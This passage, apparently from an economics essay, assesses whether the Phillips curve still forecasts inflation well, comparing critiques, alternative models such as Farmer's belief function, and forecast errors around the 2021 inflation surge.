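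Hall found the same pattern in individual industries. Between the end of 2007 and the end of 2009, home construction fell at an annual rate of 17 percent, but its price fell by only 3.4 percent a year. Hall did not think a reluctance to cut prices could explain this, because the prices of individual products rise and fall all the time. He thought something had to be holding the average across all products steady, but he did not claim to know what. His own model let prices rise at a constant rate, an approximation he said made sense only after many years of low and stable inflation.

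Hall's argument is decisive against the accelerationist curve but not against the anchored one, which never implied deepening deflation. His case was also helped by measuring inflation with professional forecasters' predictions for the year ahead, which barely moved in 2010, while actual core PCE inflation fell to 0.8 percent. His constant inflation rate would have forecast well for the next ten years but very badly in 2021. Hall has since changed his position, and his 2025 work with Kudlyak allows for a steep curve with a natural unemployment rate that follows the actual rate.

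By 2018 such doubts had spread. US unemployment was 4.1 percent, below Fed policymakers' 4.6 percent estimate of the natural rate, yet underlying inflation had slowed. At the same association's meeting that January, Hall called the curve "a terrible idea", according to Bloomberg's *Fed's Monetary Policy Lodestar Attacked at Economists' Gathering* (2018). Stanley Fischer, a former vice chair of the Fed, argued with him vigorously but conceded that the curve "doesn't work anymore". James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Fed, thought the effect of low unemployment on inflation was nonexistent or very small. Blanchard asked whether economists should reject the natural-rate hypothesis and saw a decent case for letting the economy overheat.

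Alan Blinder of Princeton University used the curve to think about policy as vice chair of the Fed in the 1990s. In Rubin's 2023 radio report, *Economists challenge maxim*, he said that he was "no longer a devotee". He changed his mind because inflation had stayed low for decades while unemployment swung widely. A central bank that successfully offsets changes in demand would produce the same record, so his reason is a stronger argument against forecasting with the curve than against the idea that slack affects prices.

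In *The Art of Paradigm Maintenance*, Storm (2023) criticises the repairs that economists made to the Phillips-curve approach after 2021, comparing them to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to their models to keep the earth at the centre. In his account, economists replaced unemployment with vacancies, warned of a wage-price spiral and made the curve nonlinear, and could then claim to explain inflation that they had failed to predict.

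His evidence on the original gaps is strong. The Congressional Budget Office's output gap was negative in all but one quarter from the start of 2021 to mid-2023, while core inflation rose from 1.7 to over 5 percent. The unemployment gap was about as tight in 1997–2001 and 2018–19 as in 2021–23, but inflation was far higher in the last period. He also shows that the bent curve rests on little data. A line fitted to the quarters from 2001 to 2019 has a slope of −0.11, which implies that lowering inflation by one point would take 9 more points of unemployment. A line fitted to only ten quarters in 2021–23 has a slope of −0.87, which implies that it would take just over one point.

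The rest of Storm's argument is less convincing. Several of the revisions he calls epicycles are older than the surge. For example, there was already evidence from cities that the curve steepens when labour is scarce, and the Fed staff had built this into their March 2021 forecast. He attributes the initial rise in inflation to supply disruptions, but the triangle model has included supply shocks since the 1970s, and knowing afterwards that they mattered gives a forecaster no way to predict them. He also cites the negative output gap as proof that relief spending did not cause the surge, although he argues elsewhere that nobody can measure such gaps reliably.

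A fair test of an added term is whether it predicts data its designers had not seen. The best-known vacancy equation predicted too much inflation when Employ America re-ran it for 2022–23, so Storm's suspicion holds up fairly well on this test.

### Replacing the equation

The comparison with ancient astronomy predates Storm's paper. Geerolf (2021), in *Should Keynesian Economics Abandon the Phillips Curve?*, recalls that Lawrence Summers used it against Keynesian economics in 1990. In 2021, Summers gave the best-known warning of inflation, using reasoning close to a Phillips curve. Critics have found it easier to list the curve's failures than to propose a better alternative. They need one because, as McLeay and Tenreyro note on VoxEU, the curve is one of the building blocks of the models that central banks use for forecasts and advice.

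The economist Roger Farmer has offered a complete replacement. The standard New Keynesian model has three equations, one for demand, one for the central bank's interest rate and a Phillips curve. Farmer and Nicolò, in *Keynesian Economics without the Phillips Curve*, keep the first two and replace the third with a "belief function", which describes how people forecast the growth of total spending in the economy. TheMoneyIllusion's *Putting NGDP into macro models* reproduces it:

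Eₜxₜ₊₁ = γxₜ + (1 − γ)Eₜ₋₁xₜ

Here xₜ is the growth of GDP in dollars, which is inflation plus the growth of real output. People adjust their forecast by a fraction γ of the difference between actual growth and the growth they had expected. If they expected 4 percent, growth was 6 percent and γ is 0.5, they now expect 5 percent. *Keynesian Economics Without the Phillips Curve* (Farmer, 2017) describes the simplest case, in which γ is 1 and people expect next year's growth to equal this year's.

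Without a Phillips curve, nothing in the model pulls unemployment back to a natural rate. It can settle at 3 percent or at 6 percent, depending on where it started and what people believe. Farmer compares unemployment, inflation and the interest rate to drunks tied together with a rope, because the three can drift anywhere but never far from one another.

Farmer and Nicolò fitted both models to US data for 1954–79 and 1983–2007 and found the data far more likely under their own model. Farmer and Nicolò (2019) later compared the models using data from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and reported in *Some International Evidence for Keynesian Economics Without the Phillips Curve* that theirs led by more than 40 log points. Someone who initially considered the two models equally probable would now favour theirs by odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one.

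Such odds compare only two models, and they can be large just because the losing model is badly wrong in one respect. Farmer and Nicolò attribute their model's success to letting unemployment, inflation and interest rates drift together for long periods, whereas the standard model makes them return to fixed levels. That is a good argument for letting trends move, as the UC-SV model does for inflation, but a weaker one against the view that slack affects inflation.

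The US samples also end before the financial crisis, so they don't test the model on either failure. The belief function would probably not have helped at the start of 2021. Nominal US GDP had hardly grown over the previous year, so with γ equal to 1, people would have expected hardly any growth in 2021, but it grew by more than 10 percent.

In July 2019 the trade publication Central Banking brought Farmer's idea to a wider audience with *Proposal to axe Phillips curve triggers controversy*, which quoted Blanchard's objection that "one cannot just ignore an equation". Andolfatto (2019) reproduces Blanchard's full reply, a Twitter message of 26 July that names Farmer. Blanchard asked whether anyone doubted that inflation would rise if the Fed pushed unemployment down to 1 percent. The relation was "complex and shifting", he wrote, "but it is there".

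Few economists would dispute Blanchard's point about cause and effect, but a forecaster also needs to know how much inflation would rise. Furman later calculated that, with the flat Phillips curve, unemployment of 1 percent would raise inflation by only about 0.4 percentage points.

David Andolfatto, then an economist at the St. Louis Fed, sided with Farmer. He agreed that a temporary cut in interest rates would lower unemployment and raise inflation for a while, but denied that the low unemployment caused the higher inflation. He built a small model in which firms choose between recruiting workers, which pays off later, and holding government debt. When firms become more optimistic, they recruit more, unemployment falls, and prices rise faster for a time, so the data would show a Phillips curve. But unemployment has no natural rate in this model, and in the long run inflation depends only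 on how fast the government's debt grows. Policy could therefore hold unemployment down permanently without raising inflation.

Andolfatto offered the model as an illustration and said he did not yet know whether such models would be useful. It would have a mixed record as a guide to inflation over a few years, because US government debt grew very fast both after 2008 and in 2020, but high inflation followed only the second time.

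Some economists saw less at stake. In April 2019, Farmer collected replies in *Replacing the Phillips Curve*. David Glasner denied that the curve was a structural relationship, meaning one that stays the same when policy changes. Stephen Williamson and Jorge Miranda-Pinto said they had stopped teaching it as structural some time ago.

Geerolf proposed a different curve, which relates unemployment to the price of things that countries cannot trade, such as housing, relative to the price of things they can. When demand rises, unemployment falls and housing becomes more expensive. If the exchange rate floats, the central bank also raises interest rates, which strengthens the currency, makes imports cheaper and can cancel the effect on total inflation. In his international data, each additional percentage point of unemployment is associated with inflation about 0.2 points lower under fixed exchange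 rates and nearly 0.3 points higher under floating ones. This would explain why economists find clear Phillips curves more easily among US states, which share a currency, than in national data.

He published the idea in September 2021 and concluded from it that fears that the Biden stimulus would start an inflationary spiral were exaggerated. His reasons were that the United States had a floating currency and that the overheating would be mostly in housing. Although he had given up the traditional Phillips curve, he reached much the same reassuring conclusion as economists who relied on a flat one. Inflation did not spiral without limit, but core PCE inflation kept rising, to more than 5 percent in early 2022, and goods contributed most to the rise in 2021.

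### The case for keeping it

Peter Hooper, Frederic Mishkin and Amir Sufi gave the best-known pre-pandemic defence of the Phillips curve in 2019, arguing that it might be hibernating rather than dead. National data from the 1950s and 1960s showed a clear slope that became steeper in tight labour markets, but both features nearly vanished from the price data after the 1980s. By then, however, the Fed had become good at offsetting changes in demand, and unemployment had seldom been far below the natural rate, so the later data were a weak test of the curve. In state and city data, they still found a slope that steepened when labour markets were tight.

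Inflation did return when the labour market became very tight, as it should have if the Phillips curve had only been "hibernating". But supply shocks arrived at the same time, so the surge does not prove the hibernation view right. The surge also began in the spring of 2021, when unemployment was close to 6 percent and a curve that steepens only in tight labour markets would still have been flat.

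The Fed staff defend their equation on narrower grounds. Peneva and colleagues presented their review to the Fed's policymakers in 2025 and concluded that the basic framework "should still be useful going forward", provided that the staff are ready to depart from it. They see no strong evidence that inflation's behavior has fundamentally changed. They rely partly on a tool by Simon Smith and Alexander Wolman that uses the whole distribution of price changes across products. Since May 2023, the tool has shown a pattern largely like that of 1995–2020.

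The staff were judging their own work, and the parts of the framework they praise have little to do with slack. They credit the assumption that long-term expectations would stay near 2 percent, and the view that most of the surge would fade as the shocks did. A forecaster could have held both views without a Phillips curve. The episode supports the anchored trend. The slack term didn't cause the failure, but it also contributed little to the later success.

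Better evidence that slack helps forecasts comes from the euro area. In *Does the Phillips curve help to forecast euro area inflation?*, Bańbura and Bobeica (2020) tested many Phillips curves on consumer prices excluding energy for 1994–2018, and repeated some of the tests for 2005–18 with the data available at the time. Some versions usually beat forecasts based on past inflation alone, but the gains were modest.

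It is hard to choose in advance which version of the Phillips curve to use. How a forecaster handled trend inflation mattered more than any other feature that changed over time. A weighted average of past inflation, with more weight on recent years, worked well in most of the sample. Long-term survey expectations also did well until the low inflation that followed the sovereign debt crisis, when they stayed too high. A simple filtered output gap was a good measure of slack overall, but after the Great Recession the estimates of institutions such as the IMF and the European Commission did better. Import prices and other foreign variables help to explain past inflation, but they did not improve the forecasts because they are hard to forecast themselves.

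Unlike Stock and Watson, who studied the United States, Bańbura and Bobeica found no link between recessions and how well the curve forecasts inflation. They recommend averaging many versions of the curve in case any one of them suddenly fails. They also quote Stock and Watson's remark that the curve's history is one of "apparently stable relationships falling apart upon publication". Ball and Mazumder had repeated the remark in 2019 and named their own 2011 article as an example.

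### What the slack term adds

The next table shows the effect of dropping slack in the two failures. It gives the RMSE, in percentage points, of three forecasts of core PCE inflation. The first is an anchored curve with a trend of 2 percent and a slope of −0.2, and it uses actual unemployment. The second drops the slack term, so it is always 2 percent. The third is the naive forecast. The natural rate is about 5 percent up to 2019 and 4 percent afterwards, and the middle row uses the years 2012, 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2019.

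| Years | Anchored curve with slack | Constant 2 percent | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Five years in 2012–19 | 0.4 | 0.3 | n/a |
| 2021–23 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Slack improved the forecasts only in the slump, and mostly in 2010, when it reduced the error from 1.2 points to 0.3. In the other two periods it made them slightly worse. Stock and Watson had found the same pattern in earlier decades, with the curve useful only when unemployment was far from the natural rate. But each row covers only a few years, and a forecaster in 2009 who used the steep slopes common at the time would not have seen the improvement.

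In 2021–23 all three methods had typical errors of more than 2 points, and those errors differed by at most 0.4 points. The naive forecast did best because it caught up with inflation in 2022. In those years, whether a forecast included slack mattered much less than how closely it followed recent inflation.

### Did the alternatives miss 2021 too?

The table lists forecasts of core PCE inflation for 2021 that forecasters made, or could have made, in the first quarter of that year. Actual inflation was 4.6 percent.

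| Method | Forecast | Too low by |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| New York Fed model | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Anchored curve, slope −0.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Constant 2 percent | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Fed staff | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Fed policymakers | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Average of all seven | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The Fed staff and policymakers came closest. Averaging the forecasts did not help because all of them were too low, and an average cannot exceed the highest forecast in it. Averaging can protect against the failure of one model, but not against a mistake that all the models share.

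Methods that use only past inflation could not have predicted the surge. Core PCE inflation had stayed between 0.9 and 2.1 percent since 2010, according to Storm's figures. The UC-SV model, which adjusts its trend slowly after a calm period, could not have forecast much more than 2 percent. It did better once inflation had risen, but Verbrugge and Zaman's Phillips curve was even more accurate.

Surveys had the best record before the pandemic. In 2013 Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared 17 types of forecast. According to *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sharma, 2026), only the forecasts that involved human judgement reliably beat a model of past inflation. These were the Blue Chip survey, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Fed staff's Greenbook. Even they reduced the naive forecast's RMSE by less than 20 percent for inflation over the following year. In 2007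 Andrew Ang and colleagues had also ranked surveys first.

That advantage largely disappeared in 2020–22. Clements found that professional forecasters beat the naive forecast in those years only for the current quarter. His results also suggest that many of them use Phillips curves. If so, replacing the equation with a survey of forecasters would not remove the problem. Different surveys also disagree. Storm cites a study of 1999–2020 by two Fed economists, Hie Joo Ahn and Chad Fulton, in which households' and professional forecasters' inflation expectations for the coming year had a correlation of only 0.17.

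**Price components** give a forecaster information that no national gap contains. The Fed staff used to follow individual prices only to forecast the next few months, but now they also build their longer forecasts from them. For example, rents on new leases for houses rose fastest in early 2022. The official measure of housing inflation also covers existing leases and did not peak until early 2023, so a forecaster who followed new leases knew something about inflation up to a year ahead.

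The same method would have been less useful at the start of 2021. A separate forecast for car prices would have depended on a forecast of the semiconductor shortage, and the staff repeatedly expected car production to recover sooner than it did.

Goulet Coulombe's neural network was the only model in this comparison whose forecasts came close to actual inflation, although he designed it when prices were already rising. The network is itself a Phillips curve with a different way of measuring the output gap, so its performance is not a reason to abandon Phillips-curve forecasting.

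Bargman and colleagues have a simpler version of this idea. They suppose that unemployment, commodity prices, expectations and the other usual predictors are all imperfect signs of one hidden variable, the overall pressure on prices. They estimate it as a weighted sum of the predictors and let inflation respond to it over the following quarters:

pressureₜ = ω₁x₁ₜ + ω₂x₂ₜ + … + ωₙxₙₜ

inflationₜ = c + β₁pressureₜ₋₁ + β₂pressureₜ₋₂ + … + β_F pressureₜ₋F

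An ordinary regression estimates a separate coefficient for each predictor at each delay. With three predictors and eight quarterly delays, it has 3 × 8 + 1 = 25 coefficients. The hidden-variable version has only 3 + 8 + 1 = 12, because all the predictors share the same pattern of delays. Having fewer coefficients makes it less likely to fit noise.

The test used 3,968 random combinations of predictors, to avoid picking a lucky one, and forecast US core PCE inflation with data from 1983 to early 2025. The new version of the Phillips curve reliably beat ordinary ones six to eight quarters ahead, roughly the horizon that matters for interest-rate decisions. Its advantage over models that use only past inflation remained small. Atkeson and Ohanian's result has therefore changed only a little, even with the inflation surge in the data and a better way of combining the predictors.

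### Projections that return to 2 percent

Fed policymakers publish their own inflation projections four times a year. In *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, an August article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, Steil and Schuster (2026) found that the median projections for two and three years ahead are almost always very close to the Fed's 2 percent target. They conclude that these projections have virtually no predictive content beyond one year. The projections are at best a sign that officials remain committed to the target, and at worst a wish presented as a forecast, which hides the uncertainty. Benn Steil had argued in July that the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, was right to stop giving guidance about future interest rates.

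The core inflation figures Storm collected show a similar pattern during the surge. In March 2021 policymakers projected 2.0 percent for 2022 and 2.1 percent for 2023. In December 2021, with inflation already above 4 percent, they projected 2.7 percent for 2022, 2.3 percent for 2023 and 2.1 percent for 2024.

This is partly because each policymaker's projection assumes that the Fed will follow the policy he or she considers appropriate. An official who projected 3 percent inflation in three years would be admitting that the policy was not appropriate. The projections are therefore closer to plans than to forecasts, and Steil and Schuster are right that readers should not confuse the two.

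Steil and Schuster's criticism applies to rival forecasts as well as to the Phillips curve. A Phillips curve with anchored expectations predicts inflation of about 2 percent once the projected gap closes, and a constant 2 percent forecast predicts it throughout. For much of the period since the mid-1990s, that constant forecast was hard to beat. Steil and Schuster also describe policymakers' forecasts as less accurate than private ones, but policymakers' forecasts from the first half of 2021 were closer to that year's inflation than those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. To publish a real forecast, a central bank would need to show how inflation might differ from the target and how the bank would respond.

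### Using the curve for scenarios

A middle position is to stop relying on the Phillips curve for a single best forecast but use it for what-if questions. Suppose the Fed wants to know how inflation would change if unemployment rose by 2 points. A model that uses only past inflation, such as UC-SV, gives the same forecast whether or not unemployment rises. The slope that Hazell and colleagues estimated from US states implies that core CPI inflation would fall by about 0.7 points if expectations didn't change. Allowing for the uncertainty in converting state estimates to national ones gives a wide range, from 0.3 to 1.1 points.

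Blinder described the same need when he gave up the curve. He called its loss "terrifying" because a central banker who had to bring inflation down would no longer quite know what to do. Andolfatto (2018) thought that inflation ultimately depended on monetary policy, not the unemployment gap, but he regretted telling others to drop Phillips-curve theory when he could have suggested adding a monetary view to it.

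Scenarios are useful only if they depart far enough from the baseline forecast. The Fed staff prepared one with stronger price pressures as early as December 2020, and by July 2021 they judged that inflation was more likely to exceed their forecast than to fall short of it. But Peneva and colleagues admit that the scenarios were too mild.

The staff could have made their forecasts bolder by using numbers that economists had already published. In March 2021 they expected unemployment of 2.7 percent in 2023. The table shows the inflation that an anchored curve with a 2 percent trend implies at that unemployment rate. The steeper slope is Ball and Mazumder's estimate for 1973–84, and the higher natural rate is close to the 6.5 percent that Gordon estimated after the financial crisis.

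| Natural rate | Slope −0.2 | Slope −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 6 percent | 2.7 | 4.3 |

The same unemployment forecast gives inflation of 2.3 to 4.3 percent, before any allowance for supply shocks or rising expectations. A policymaker who saw all four figures would have had more reason to prepare for high inflation than one who saw only the first. The table would still not have shown when the surge would start, because unemployment was well above 4 percent for most of 2021. To predict the timing, the staff would have needed a separate shortage scenario in which goods prices rose much faster and for much longer than after the 2011 earthquake in Japan.
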